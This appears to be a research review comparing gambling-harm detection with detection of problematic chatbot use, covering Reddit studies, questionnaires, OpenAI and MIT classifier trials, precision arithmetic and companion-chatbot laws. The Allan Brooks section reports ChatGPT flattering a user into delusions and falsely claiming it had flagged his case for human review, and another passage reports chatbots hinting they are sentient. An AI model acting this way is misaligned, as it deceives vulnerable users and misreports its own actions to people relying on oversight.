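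Chatbot use can damage judgement in at least two ways. One is that people hand over their thinking to the chatbot. Dagnino and colleagues cite evidence that students who use AI tools solve more problems correctly but understand the concepts less well. The other is that, as Treuer and Incze (2026) suggest in *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk*, intensive use may reinforce false beliefs in vulnerable people and, in rare cases, contribute to psychotic symptoms. Their viewpoint article draws on early clinical observations, so it can't show how often this happens.

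A detector would have to analyse both sides of the conversation to find reinforced delusions. Suppose a man spends ten minutes each night asking a chatbot whether his neighbours are spying on him, and the chatbot treats the idea as a little more plausible with each reply. He may show no sign of addiction or of affection for the chatbot, yet he could be in more danger than someone who chats for hours.

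### What users describe on Reddit

The most detailed evidence for an addiction-like pattern comes from people's own accounts on the discussion site Reddit. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, searched 14 Reddit forums for posts and comments in which people described their own addictive chatbot use. They analysed 334 entries and identified three types:

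- Escapist roleplay (125 entries): the user is absorbed in fictional worlds and characters, and often prefers them to real life.
- Pseudosocial companionship (86 entries): the user treats the chatbot as a friend, partner or therapist.
- Epistemic rabbit holes (13 entries): the user compulsively asks one question after another, often in the belief that this is productive.

The other 110 entries had no assigned type. The types overlap, since a person can fall in love with a character in a story, and in such cases the researchers had to agree on a primary type. The distinction may still matter for helping people. All four companionship users who had tried to build real relationships found that it helped, but none of the three roleplay users who tried it did. Roleplay users did better with substitutes such as writing or drawing. Seven people are far too few to settle this, but the result makes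 sense if the two groups want different things from a chatbot.

*Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (Namvarpour, Brofsky and colleagues, 2026) studied teenagers who used Character.AI, an app for talking to fictional characters. The researchers searched the app's Reddit forum for words such as "addict", "obsess" and "unhealthy". Removing duplicates and deleted posts left 5,535. A language model picked out 497 that seemed to come from people aged 13 to 17, and a manual check reduced these to 318. One researcher then sorted passages into Griffiths' six components and discussed the decisions with the team.

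| Component | Shen and colleagues: share of the 197 entries that reported symptoms | Namvarpour and colleagues: most common form, as a share of 318 posts |
|---|---|---|
| Salience | 55% | Feeling attached to bots, 14% |
| Conflict | 32% | Frustration with their own use, 19% |
| Relapse | 23% | Quitting and coming back, 5% |
| Withdrawal | 19% | Upset about changes to the app, 7% |
| Mood modification | 14% | Using the app to feel better, 4% |
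| Tolerance | Not seen in the usual sense | Casual use that became serious, 4% |

Some of the teenagers described serious harm. They wrote about skipping classes and meals, losing sleep, giving up hobbies and no longer replying to friends. Several had deleted the app many times but always reinstalled it.

The match with Griffiths' model is less impressive than it appears in the table. Both teams searched for posts about addiction and then used his components to classify what they found. This method can find examples of each component, but it can't show that addiction describes these people better than, say, loneliness or depression. Namvarpour and colleagues acknowledge that the model may have oversimplified the teenagers' emotions.

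Some of the categories are also loosely defined. A teenager who is upset because an update removed a favourite character might be in withdrawal, or might just be sad, as people are when a television series ends. When the companion app Replika removed its erotic roleplay feature, users reacted with grief and anger. *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* compares this reaction to withdrawal, but the same doubt applies. *When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable*, an editorial, leaves open whether trouble adapting to such a change indicates anything more than an understandable reaction to loss.

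These posts can't be used to estimate how common the problem is. The Character.AI forum has over 2.5 million members, but dividing 318 by that number would be meaningless, because most members may never post about their use and many teenagers don't give their age. People who use the app happily also have little reason to write about addiction. The accounts in the posts can't be verified, and they don't establish whether the chatbot caused the trouble. A depressed teenager, for example, might stop seeing friends before starting to talk to bots.

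A larger sample of posts has the same weaknesses. Zhu, Coifman and Jin (2026) collected 2,428 posts from two forums for *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse*. Their software classed 176 as mainly about addiction and dependency, and 153 as mainly about relapse, recovery and support. But one of the forums is r/ChatbotAddiction, where such posts are likely to be common.

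Self-selection also hides some kinds of harm more than others, because people who post have usually noticed that something is wrong. Someone convinced that a chatbot has confirmed his suspicions about the neighbours is unlikely to post asking how to quit.

### The dispute over "addiction"

Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux (2025), in *People are not becoming "AIholic"*, questioned the idea of ChatGPT addiction. Shen and colleagues summarise the objection as too little evidence that people suffered negative consequences or became less able to function, and reply that their Reddit entries give concrete examples. That is a fair answer to the claim that nobody has reported harm, but it doesn't establish a distinct disorder, because the accounts are unverified and many of the people had other problems, such as loneliness or excessive daydreaming.

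*Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) describes a critical review of 12 studies of robots and chatbots, led by Onour Impram and Attila Szabo and published in *Addictive Behaviors Reports*. The review concluded more broadly that none of this evidence amounts to true attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction. Liking a chatbot or using it often is not enough for attachment. In classic attachment theory, a bond has four functions: the person wants to stay close to the other, turns to them in distress, draws enough security from them to explore the world, and suffers when separated.

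In one of the 12 studies, a survey of students who used Replika, 90% reported loneliness and 90% felt moderate to high social support from the chatbot. A student can feel supported without being distressed when the app is down, so this result alone can't establish attachment. It also can't establish addiction, which would require signs such as loss of control or continued use despite harm.

The review's 12 studies are not a complete set, two of them had not been peer reviewed, and the records of the original search were lost. The reviewers rechecked every study they included, but outsiders can't fully retrace how those studies were chosen. *Human-AI attachment* is also more favourable to the idea of attachment, and cites studies in which chatbots such as Replika prompted behaviour similar to attachment between people.

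The critics are probably right that researchers haven't yet shown a distinct addiction to chatbots, but some people may still be unable to stop. A chatbot company could help a user who has lost sleep for a month and failed three times to quit, whether or not the problem is called addiction. The name matters more when researchers choose a questionnaire, because a detector trained on addiction scores will predict addiction as that questionnaire defines it.

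### Questionnaires without a standard cut-off

Researchers have written several questionnaires specifically for AI use. Dagnino and colleagues describe the first four in this table, and *When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable* describes the last.

| Questionnaire | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale | Symptoms modelled on internet gaming disorder |
| LLM Dependence Scale | Trust in the chatbot's answers, and separately withdrawal, tolerance and impairment |
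| AI Chatbot Dependence Scale | Questions drawn from interviews and from scales for AI and other technology |
| Dependence on AI scale | Feeling vulnerable, worry about performance and image, need for approval, fear of becoming obsolete |
| AI Attachment Scale (15 items) | Emotional closeness, replacing human contact, moral regard for the AI |

Other teams adapted scales for social media, smartphones or computers. One study even took seven items from a scale for fast-food addiction.

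Questionnaires about problematic chatbot use often don't match what the researchers set out to measure. One produces a single score from answers to "I find it difficult to stop using ChatGPT", "ChatGPT is like an intimate friend" and "I always prefer to use ChatGPT to find information". Someone who agrees only with the last of these may just find ChatGPT useful. Of the six studies that Dagnino and colleagues classed as studies of emotional dependence, only one mainly measured it, while four measured addiction-like behaviour.

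Several teams validated their questionnaires with factor analysis, a statistical method that finds which answers tend to go together. This can show that a set of questions measures something consistent, but not that high scorers are being harmed. To show harm, researchers would need to compare the scores with an independent assessment, and there is no official diagnosis of chatbot addiction to use for this.

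The PGSI includes questions about consequences such as borrowing money, and its cut-off stays the same from year to year. Chatbot researchers can use a cut-off from another disorder, but they risk classifying harmless use as problematic. The DSM-5, for example, lists nine criteria for internet gaming disorder and requires at least five within 12 months. A programmer who works with a chatbot all day would meet five if she thinks about her prompts over lunch (preoccupation), gets irritable when the service is down (withdrawal), uses it for more tasks every month (tolerance), no longer reads the programming forums she used to enjoy (loss of interests) and chats with it to unwind after a bad day (escapism). A clinician would notice if her work, health and friendships were fine, but a questionnaire that only counts symptoms would still classify her use as problematic.

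*A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* warns that researchers' own questionnaires based on addiction symptoms may confuse emotional dependence with functional dependence, which is reliance on the chatbot as a tool. A programmer's irritation when the service is down, for instance, may only mean that she can't get on with her work.

Questionnaires can also miss people. *Attachment Styles and AI Chatbot Interactions* (2026) cites a study in which 92.9% of students showed companionship-style behaviour in their chat logs, but only 11.8% said they used AI for companionship. The size of the gap depends partly on how broadly the researchers defined this behaviour, and the behaviour need not be harmful. Still, a student who doesn't think of a chatbot as company will probably answer "no" to a question about emotional reliance.

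More than half of the studies in Dagnino and colleagues' review sampled college or university students, and almost all surveyed people only once. The same survey score may mean something different for a retired person or a 14-year-old. Surveying people once also can't show whether depression leads to heavy chatbot use or the other way round.

### Why hours are a poor measure of harm

Ruth and Callum are invented users of the same character app. Both talk to it from nine until midnight every night, or 21 hours a week. Ruth is a retired teacher who writes detective stories with it and reads them to her writing group. She sleeps well and looks forward to the evenings. Callum is 19 and talks to a character he thinks of as his girlfriend. He has stopped answering his friends, lies awake after logging off and has failed two courses. He has deleted the app four times but has gone back to it each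 time.

A threshold of 20 hours a week would flag both users, and a threshold of 25 would flag neither. The time of day doesn't distinguish them either, because they use the app at the same hours.

Gambling losses are a better measure, though far from perfect. An operator that knew its customers' incomes could roughly estimate how much a given loss hurt each of them. Knowing how much free time Ruth and Callum have wouldn't help nearly as much, because the hours that harm Callum are good for Ruth. The effect depends on what the chatbot has replaced. Three hours of chatting might replace television, sleep or dinner with friends, and the company's records don't show which.

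A problem can also grow while hours stay the same, and a marker that tracks changes in hours would miss it. Shen and colleagues found that people described using chatbots for more things more often than they described needing ever more time. They opened more conversations, handed over more tasks or sought new kinds of emotional support. Callum might have begun with three hours a night of homework help and later spent the same three hours asking the character about every decision he makes.

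Very high total hours are still a reason to look more closely. One teenager in Namvarpour and colleagues' study reported 89 hours of screen time in a week, almost 13 hours a day, which leaves little room for both school and sleep.

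## Which signals in chatbot logs go with problematic use

In March 2025, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published two linked studies that compared people's use of ChatGPT with their questionnaire answers, much as gambling researchers compare account data with PGSI scores. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) reports an analysis of over 3 million real conversations and a survey of more than 4,000 users. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a 28-day randomised trial with 981 people. In both studies, the heaviest users showed more signs of dependence, but neither study can establish that heavy use caused it.

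### Classifiers that look for emotional cues

A classifier in these studies is a written instruction for a language model to check a conversation for one feature. For the "pet name" classifier, for instance, the model reads a snippet of chat and answers yes, no or unsure to whether the chatbot's last message calls the user something like "honey" or "sweetie". Phang and colleagues wrote 25 classifiers and ran them in two stages so that they didn't have to run all 25 on every conversation.

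1. Five broad classifiers check a whole conversation for loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, self-esteem and possible dependence on the chatbot.
2. Twenty narrower ones look for specific cues. Twelve cover the user's messages (such as seeking support or expressing affection), six cover the chatbot's messages, and two cover a message together with its reply. Each runs only if a related broad classifier has come back positive.

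In the trial version, one flagged message marks the whole conversation. If a classifier wrongly flags one message in 200, it will wrongly mark about 1% of two-message conversations but 63% of 200-message conversations, so long conversations can look emotional just because they are long. The researchers also checked each classifier against only a small set of examples. They present the results as descriptive statistics and don't claim high precision for any single conversation.

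The platform study focused on Advanced Voice Mode, which lets people talk to ChatGPT aloud. It compared a random sample of voice users with "power users", who had ranked among the top 1,000 senders of voice messages on at least one day. Power users triggered every classifier more often, and some more than twice as often. But most of the roughly 6,000 power users who spoke mainly English rarely or never triggered most classifiers. The cues were concentrated in about a tenth of them, and a few people triggered a given classifier in more than half of their conversations.

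The survey drew 4,076 replies, 1,743 of them from power users. Power users and other respondents gave broadly similar answers, though power users were slightly more likely to consider ChatGPT a friend and slightly more upset by changes to its voice or personality. For about 400 people, the researchers could match survey answers with classifier results. Those who considered ChatGPT a friend more often triggered both the broad classifiers and the narrower ones for affection and seeking support. The classifiers therefore detect something that people also report about themselves. But calling a chatbot a friend isn't in itself harmful, and Ruth, who enjoys writing detective stories with hers, might call it one too.

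Phang and colleagues also followed power users over time. They fitted a straight line through the daily share of each person's conversations that triggered a classifier, as gambling researchers do with daily stakes. The line was flat or falling for most users and rising for a small group. The researchers didn't know enough about the people in this group to tell whether the chatbot or events in their lives had caused the rise.

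### Heavy use in the 28-day trial

The researchers recruited 2,539 people and asked them to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day, but only 981 completed the trial. They randomly assigned each participant to one of three versions (text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice) and one of three kinds of conversation (set personal questions, set practical questions or a free choice of topic). Questionnaires measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

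Most participants used the chatbot for little more than the minimum time. The average was 5.3 minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged 28. The top tenth by total time, about 98 people, socialised less by the end and scored higher on dependence and problematic use. Their most common set-up was the engaging voice with a free choice of topic. Across all participants, more time per day went with worse results on all four measures, and heavier users also triggered the emotional classifiers more often.

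The researchers randomly assigned each participant a version of ChatGPT and a kind of conversation, but participants decided how long to chat. Suppose one participant's partner moves out in the second week. She starts talking to ChatGPT for 20 minutes each evening instead of five, and ends the study lonelier. The analysis adjusts for her age, gender and initial loneliness but not for the break-up, so her case strengthens the link between long chats and loneliness even if the chats did her no harm.

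The trial also had no group without a chatbot. Participants as a whole became slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that holidays or the time of year could explain both changes.

Few participants seem to have had a serious problem. After the first week, the average score was 1.45 for dependence and 1.20 for problematic use, on scales that start at 1. Callum, who talks to his character for three hours a night, uses a chatbot more than six times as much as the trial's heaviest user, so the results may not apply to people like him.

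On the real platform, most classifiers were positive three to ten times as often in voice conversations as in text. In the trial, which randomly assigned people to voice or text, emotional cues in the chatbot's messages were more common in text. Much of the gap on the platform may therefore come from differences in who chooses voice, rather than from voice itself making conversations more emotional.

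### Later studies and a contrary trial

*Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (Suh, Hadley and Saha, 2026) suggests that problematic use is more closely linked to why people use a chatbot than to how often they use it. The researchers asked 114 adults why they used AI and surveyed them again a year later. Those who had wanted company or escape scored higher on problematic use, and so, to some extent, did those who had wanted entertainment or practical help. In the second survey, problematic use had a correlation of 0.69 with using AI to manage feelings or overcome difficulties, and 0.44 with how often people used it.

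That second correlation is partly a result of how problematic use was measured, because the scale covers turning to the chatbot to relieve anxiety. Suh and colleagues also left out two of the scale's original questions because another part of their survey covered similar ground. Those questions were about distress when the chatbot is unavailable and failed attempts to cut down, which are among the clearest signs of lost control. Only seven of the 114 people scored above the midpoint.

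Users of companion apps show a similar pattern. *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being* (2026), published in *Nature Human Behaviour*, examines Character.AI users. The data include a survey of 1,131 users and 413,509 messages from 244 participants (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025, preprint). Intense use went with lower well-being among people with few real-world relationships, especially if they mainly wanted companionship (Stanford University, 2026). People who were more willing to share sensitive information also had lower well-being, although confiding in other people usually goes with higher well-being. But some intense users did well, particularly those who were proud of their use or found it meaningful.

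The result on self-disclosure seems to conflict with the OpenAI and MIT trial. In the trial, participants assigned to personal conversations ended up slightly lonelier than those who chose their own topics, but less dependent and with less problematic use, after adjustment for time spent. The most likely explanation is that the trial gave everyone in the personal group the same questions, such as what they were most grateful for, while Character.AI users choose what to reveal. People in trouble have more to confide, so self-disclosure could be a useful marker of harm without causing it.

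Many of the same researchers have since surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026, *Living with AI Companions*). Those who had used the app intensively tended to keep doing so, and continued intensive use went with less time with other people and lower well-being. The effect was small. Use that was one standard deviation more intense at the start was linked, through continued use, to well-being about 0.03 standard deviations lower a year later. The follow-up survey measured use, social contact and well-being at the same time, so people may have turned to the app because they were already seeing less of others.

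*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises an experiment with contrasting results. It assigned 183 people to chat with an AI companion or play word games every day for 21 days. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or human relationships, and four weeks later the word games had proved more habit-forming. Three weeks is short, and people assigned to a companion may differ from those who seek one out. However, this trial had a chatbot-free comparison group, which the OpenAI and MIT trial lacked.

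Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) randomised how strongly an AI encouraged users to form a relationship with it. This design can test whether a product feature causes dependence, which a survey of heavy users can't.

### What detectors find in companion chats

Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Reliance to Overreliance*, looked for warning signs in 114 transcripts donated by 110 adult users of Replika and Character.AI. Human coders labelled each message for 14 behaviours related to overreliance, such as seeking comfort from the AI or letting it settle emotional questions. They separately labelled harms that seemed to arise from the relationship with the chatbot, such as distress or loss of confidence.

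At least one of the 14 behaviours appeared in 72 transcripts (63.2%), but only 12 transcripts (10.5%) contained a harm. If an alarm flagged every transcript with any of these behaviours, at most 17% of the flagged transcripts (12 of 72) would contain a harm. The two most common behaviours, sharing details of one's private life and treating the AI as a genuine companion, are what many people use these apps for.

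Nguyen and colleagues then tested whether three openly available language models could find the same behaviours. At least one set-up met the researchers' standard for 12 of the 14. No set-up met it for statements that the user no longer needed to talk to other people, or for compulsive return to the chatbot. These are among the behaviours closest to loss of control, but the coders had found only five examples of the first and one of the second. Compulsive return is also hard to see in a transcript because it is a pattern across days. Only 63 participants had usable timestamps, and half of those histories covered less than about two and a half hours.

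The good test results for the other behaviours would probably not hold for ordinary traffic. One message in five was a true example in the tests, but the coders found claims that only the AI could meet the user's needs in just 16 of 12,726 user messages. Suppose a detector finds 90% of the true examples in such a test with a precision of 90%, which means it wrongly flags 2.5% of the other messages. Across the 12,726 messages, it would find about 14 of the 16 true examples and raise about 318 false alarms, for a precision of 4%. The true figure might be somewhat better, because the researchers deliberately included difficult negative examples in the tests, but they also warn against applying their precision figures to real traffic.

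### The Allan Brooks transcripts

For nearly a month in 2025, ChatGPT encouraged a user named Allan Brooks to believe that the fate of the world depended on him and that he had discovered critical weaknesses in the internet. Fortune (2025) reported that he later worried he had an undiagnosed mental disorder. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, got his permission to study the transcripts, which contain more than a million words.

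Adler ran some of the classifiers that OpenAI and MIT released on parts of the transcripts. In a sample of 200 messages, more than 85% of ChatGPT's showed "unwavering agreement", according to *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT’s delusional spirals*. More than 90% affirmed that Brooks was unique, Futurism reports.

These classifiers flagged the chatbot's side of the conversation, whereas gambling markers describe only the customer. They might catch a man who spends ten minutes a night asking whether his neighbours are spying on him, whom a marker based on hours would miss. But the percentages come from one man's transcripts, which Adler chose because he knew they had ended badly. Before using the classifiers to detect problematic use, a company would need to know how many harmless conversations also score above 85%, since a chatbot helping someone plan a birthday party may also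 agree with nearly everything.

*Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) describes problems that did not involve classifiers. After Brooks realised the truth, he asked ChatGPT to report the conversation to OpenAI. ChatGPT replied that it had done so and that the case was marked for human review. This was false, and OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT has no such function. Brooks then wrote to OpenAI's support team about severe psychological harm. One reply explained how to change the name ChatGPT used for him, and the next gave general advice about checking ChatGPT's answers.

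British gambling rules require operators to monitor a set of indicators that includes contact from the customer, and this is a very clear example. Better detection would not have helped Brooks at that point, because he had already told the company what was wrong. It might have helped weeks earlier, but only if someone had been responsible for acting on the flags. OpenAI called the classifiers a first step when it released them and didn't commit to using them.

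*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examined a larger set of such cases, with 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. A language model labelled the messages using 28 codes. It labelled 15.5% of users' messages as showing delusional thinking and 21.2% of the chatbots' messages as claiming or hinting that the chatbot was sentient. After a message in which either side expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. Romantic messages may keep people talking, or people who are already absorbed may be more likely to send them.

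This study had no comparison group of unharmed users, so it can't show which codes distinguish harmful conversations from harmless ones. It does give a rare check on precision, because two researchers read every message that the software had labelled as expressing suicidal or violent thoughts. They confirmed 69 of 81 suicidal messages (85%) and 82 of 133 violent ones (62%). Precision would probably be lower among ordinary users, who express such thoughts less often.

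### Gambling markers and their chatbot counterparts

The table below pairs gambling markers from each of the five families with the nearest equivalent in chatbot use. "Tested" means researchers compared the measure in real logs with questionnaire answers from the same people. "Partly tested" means the evidence is less direct, and "untested" means none of these studies examined the measure in logs.

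| Family | Gambling marker | Chatbot counterpart | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Play | Amount staked or lost | Minutes of use per day | Tested | More time went with more dependence and problematic use (Fang and colleagues) |
| Play | Escalation of stakes | Escalation of use or emotional content | Partly tested | Emotional cues rose for a minority, with no comparison with harm (Phang and colleagues) |
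| Payment | Repeat or failed deposits | Hitting a message limit or paying for more | Untested | None |
| Engagement | Session length | Length of a conversation | Partly tested | Longer after romantic messages, but only among harmed users (Moore and colleagues) |
| Engagement | Night play | Share of messages sent at night | Untested | None |
| Engagement | Range of products | Narrowing of topics | Untested | None |
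| Tool use | Removing a limit | Return after a stated wish to stop | Partly tested | One case of compulsive return, which no detector found (Nguyen and colleagues) |
| Tool use | Gambling again after self-exclusion | Deletion and reinstallation | Untested | Users' own accounts on Reddit |
| Profile | Age | Age | Partly tested | Older people reported more problematic use in a survey of 114 (Suh and colleagues) |

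Session length is likely to produce many false alarms. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real-world chatbot use, instructs its classifier not to treat even intensive conversations of more than 100 messages as a sign of dependence without other evidence. It also rates affection for the chatbot on a separate scale.

Escalating use has a similar weakness as a signal. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that people generally use ChatGPT more often and for a wider range of tasks over time. A student who doubles her use before an exam, for example, may just be learning more.

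It is unclear whether a narrower or wider range of topics should count as a marker of problematic use. One person in Zhu and colleagues' collection of posts had exchanged almost 13,000 messages with the same chatbot, which suggests that their interests had narrowed. But the Reddit accounts of addiction often described a widening range of uses, and gambling harm is also associated with a wider range of products.

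Night use would be the easiest gap to fill, because a company would only need to survey a sample of users and compare their answers with the times of their messages. Whether users return after saying they want to stop is harder to measure but probably more informative, because it combines what the person wanted with what they then did. For example, a company would have a record of both if a user told a chatbot character on Monday that he was deleting the app for good and logged in again on Wednesday.

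A user's reaction to an outage may also be a marker of problematic chatbot use, one with no close equivalent in gambling. A user in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers and companion chatbots, described having a panic attack when they found the site was down. A company could count how often people try to log in while its service is down, though someone with a deadline would also keep trying.

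### How common is emotional reliance?

The best-known estimate, from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), is that 0.15% of users active in a given week, and 0.03% of messages, showed potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* put weekly users at more than 800 million, so 0.15% is at least 1.2 million people.

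To make the estimate, OpenAI wrote a detailed guide that distinguishes healthy engagement from what it calls emotional reliance, such as exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of relationships, well-being or obligations. It then measured how often signs of emotional reliance appeared in real traffic. The company warned that the figures could change significantly as its methods improved, and that it had to accept some false positives to detect a useful share of cases. It didn't publish its detection system's hit rate or precision.

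OpenAI reported that clinicians agreed 71% to 77% of the time when they judged whether the chatbot's replies were desirable. They might agree more or less often about whether a user is dependent. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) raised its count of weekly users to more than 900 million but gave no new estimate of emotional reliance.

Suppose the 0.15% estimate is right and a detector works as well as PwC's gambling model, which had a hit rate of 73.3% and a false-positive rate of 10.9%. Among 800 million users, 1.2 million would have the problem, and the detector would correctly flag about 880,000 of them. The table shows how precision changes with the false-positive rate if the hit rate stays the same.

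| False-positive rate | Users wrongly flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 10.9% (PwC's model) | 87 million | 1% |
| 1% | 8 million | 10% |
| 0.11% | 880,000 | 50% |
| 0.01% | 80,000 | 92% |

With PwC's error rates, only about one flag in 100 would be right. For half the flags to be right, the false-positive rate would have to be about 100 times lower. Judging single messages would be harder, because at a base rate of 0.03%, only about one flag in 500 would be right with PwC's error rates.

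A company could improve precision by checking only its heaviest users. Suppose the 1% of users who spend the most time include a third of those with the problem. The base rate in this group would then be 5%, and PwC's rates would give a precision of 26%. But the company would miss the other two-thirds, including anyone whose delusions grow during short nightly chats. Companion apps may have a higher base rate. If 10.5% of their users were being harmed, as in Nguyen and colleagues' transcripts, precision would be 44%, though the people who donated those chats may not be typical users.

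The base rate in these calculations comes from a classifier, so it includes the classifier's mistakes. If OpenAI counted the users its system flagged, and the system wrongly flagged 0.1% of unaffected users, then about two-thirds of the 0.15% would be false alarms. If the system also had PwC's hit rate, the true figure would be about 0.07%. If it made no false alarms but found only half of the people with the problem, the true figure would be 0.3%.

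A system that flags only 0.15% of users can't have a false-positive rate much above 0.15%, so the very low rates in the table are achievable. We still don't know how many people such a cautious system misses. OpenAI can't learn this from its own flags and would have to survey or interview a sample of users whom the system didn't flag.

### What people reveal, and what monitoring costs

Chat logs can contain signs of distress or a damaged relationship, which gambling account records almost never contain. A user may write about both in one evening, along with a failed attempt to quit.

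These statements still need interpretation, because a user who writes "I can't live without you" may be speaking as a character in a story. Nguyen and colleagues removed 41 of their original 155 transcripts by hand because those transcripts contained only roleplay. A company would have to make that distinction automatically. Moore and colleagues had to revise their software's instructions repeatedly so that it would distinguish roleplay from sincere statements, and they warn that the software can also miss euphemisms for suicide.

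The main objection to searching the logs is that they contain so much personal detail. The Next Web (2026) reported that 23% of people under 30 said they had confided in a chatbot before telling a person. To find the 0.15% of users who may be too attached, a company has to analyse the private conversations of the other 99.85% as well. If employees then read the flagged chats and the detector has a precision of 1%, they read the confidences of 99 unaffected people for every person they might help. People who know this may stop confiding or choose their words more carefully, which would also make the detector less accurate.

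Companies can make analysing chat logs less intrusive. In the OpenAI and MIT study of real conversations, only software processed the text, and the researchers kept the classifiers' results but not the messages. However, they linked those results to internal user identifiers to follow people over time. Even without the messages, a record that an account shows signs of loneliness and dependence is sensitive, and it could be valuable to a marketing department.

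Strict privacy also makes it harder for outsiders to check a company's claims. Lindahl (2026), in *CMU Researchers Study Risks of AI Companionship*, describes a Carnegie Mellon team that wants to find early warning signs but has little access to real conversations, so it is using court documents and simulated chats. Court cases show how some relationships with chatbots ended in disaster, but not how many similar ones ended harmlessly. Moore and colleagues want companies to share anonymised records of harm with independent researchers, including borderline cases in which nobody reported harm. That would help measure false alarms. As with betting histories, though, removing names may not be enough to protect people's privacy.

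Timestamps reveal much less about users than messages do, but they can't distinguish Ruth from Callum. Another compromise is to run classifiers only on the chatbot's replies, as Adler did for agreement and flattery. The company would then be inspecting its own product more than its customers, although the replies often repeat what the user has just confided.

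## What chatbot companies and lawmakers do about overuse

Gambling operators are supposed to identify customers who may be in trouble and respond to each one. Chatbot companies and lawmakers mostly don't try to identify such users. A break reminder appears after a set time, and a time limit applies to every user under 18. These measures need no risk score, so they avoid the false alarms that a detector would raise among hundreds of millions of users. But they can't distinguish a user who enjoys writing detective stories with a chatbot from one who can't stop using it.

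### Break reminders

On 4 August 2025, OpenAI added reminders to ChatGPT that encourage users to take a break but don't force them to. According to 9to5Mac's *OpenAI updating ChatGPT to encourage healthier use* (2025), the company promised "gentle reminders during long sessions" and said it would keep adjusting when they appear.

Three laws now in force also require reminders, though of different kinds. New York requires companion chatbots to tell users regularly that they aren't communicating with a human, but its rule doesn't mention breaks (New York State Senate, *Section 1702 Notifications*, 2025). California's companion chatbot act, SB 243, requires reminders to take a break, but only for users the company knows are minors (AGORA, *California SB 243 (Companion Chatbots 2025)*). China's rules on humanlike AI cover everyone who uses a service that offers continuing emotional interaction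 (full Japanese translation by the law firm City-Yuwa, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法*, 2026).

The table shows how these laws and a stricter California law that takes effect next year would apply to someone who chats from 9 pm until midnight.

| Law | Who it covers | What happens | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, Section 1702 | All users | Notice at 9 pm and midnight that the chatbot isn't human | In force since November 2025 |
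| California, SB 243 | Known minors | Reminder at midnight to take a break and that the chatbot isn't human | In force since January 2026 |
| China, Interim Measures | All users | Reminder at 11 pm about time spent | In force since 15 July 2026 |
| California, Adam's Law | Minors | Session ends at 10 pm unless a parent has changed the limit | Time limits start on 1 July 2027 |

Summaries of the Chinese rule differ on who must receive the two-hour reminder. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) links it to users who show signs of dependence. In the full text, the reminder is a separate duty that applies to every user, and Just Security interprets it the same way.

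A reminder after two or three hours would have reached almost nobody in the trial by OpenAI and MIT, where the heaviest user averaged 28 minutes a day. The man who asks each night whether his neighbours are spying on him would never see one. Callum would see one, at least in New York or China, but he already knows that his girlfriend is a chatbot.

An early version of SB 243, which the California Senate Judiciary Committee analysed, included two provisions that lawmakers later dropped. It would have sent the three-hour notice to all users, and it would have made companies take reasonable steps to stop chatbots from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals, as slot machines do.

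California's legal requirement for break reminders may soon lapse temporarily. On 10 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law. The law is named after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025 (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). It replaces SB 243's rules for minors and takes effect on 1 January 2027, but most of its duties start only on 1 July (Eichen and Leong, 2026, *Adam's Law*). The text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) sets no later date for removing the old reminder requirement. California therefore seems to have no legal requirement for break reminders in the first half of 2027, though companies may well keep them.

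### Age limits and time limits

From July 2027, Adam's Law will limit minors to one hour per session and two hours a day by default. It will also turn off push notifications and the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations by default. Only a parent who has linked an account can change these settings. Parents must also be able to block access altogether for a child under 16.

If Callum were 17, these defaults would cut his use of the app from 21 hours a week to 14. He could easily make up the difference on another company's app, because the daily limit covers only chatbots that the same company controls. With three companies' apps, he could chat for six hours a day. Gambling limits that apply separately at each operator have the same weakness. The Californian law also doesn't define when a session ends, so a teenager who stops for a snack after 55 minutes might get another full hour, although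 the daily limit would still apply.

Companies must either determine each user's age or give everyone the protections for children. Ruth, who is 70, could therefore lose her detective story after an hour if the company hasn't established that she is an adult. The law may affect many people in her position because it defines companion chatbots by what they can do. Eichen and Leong expect the law to cover some general-purpose chatbots as well as apps sold as companions.

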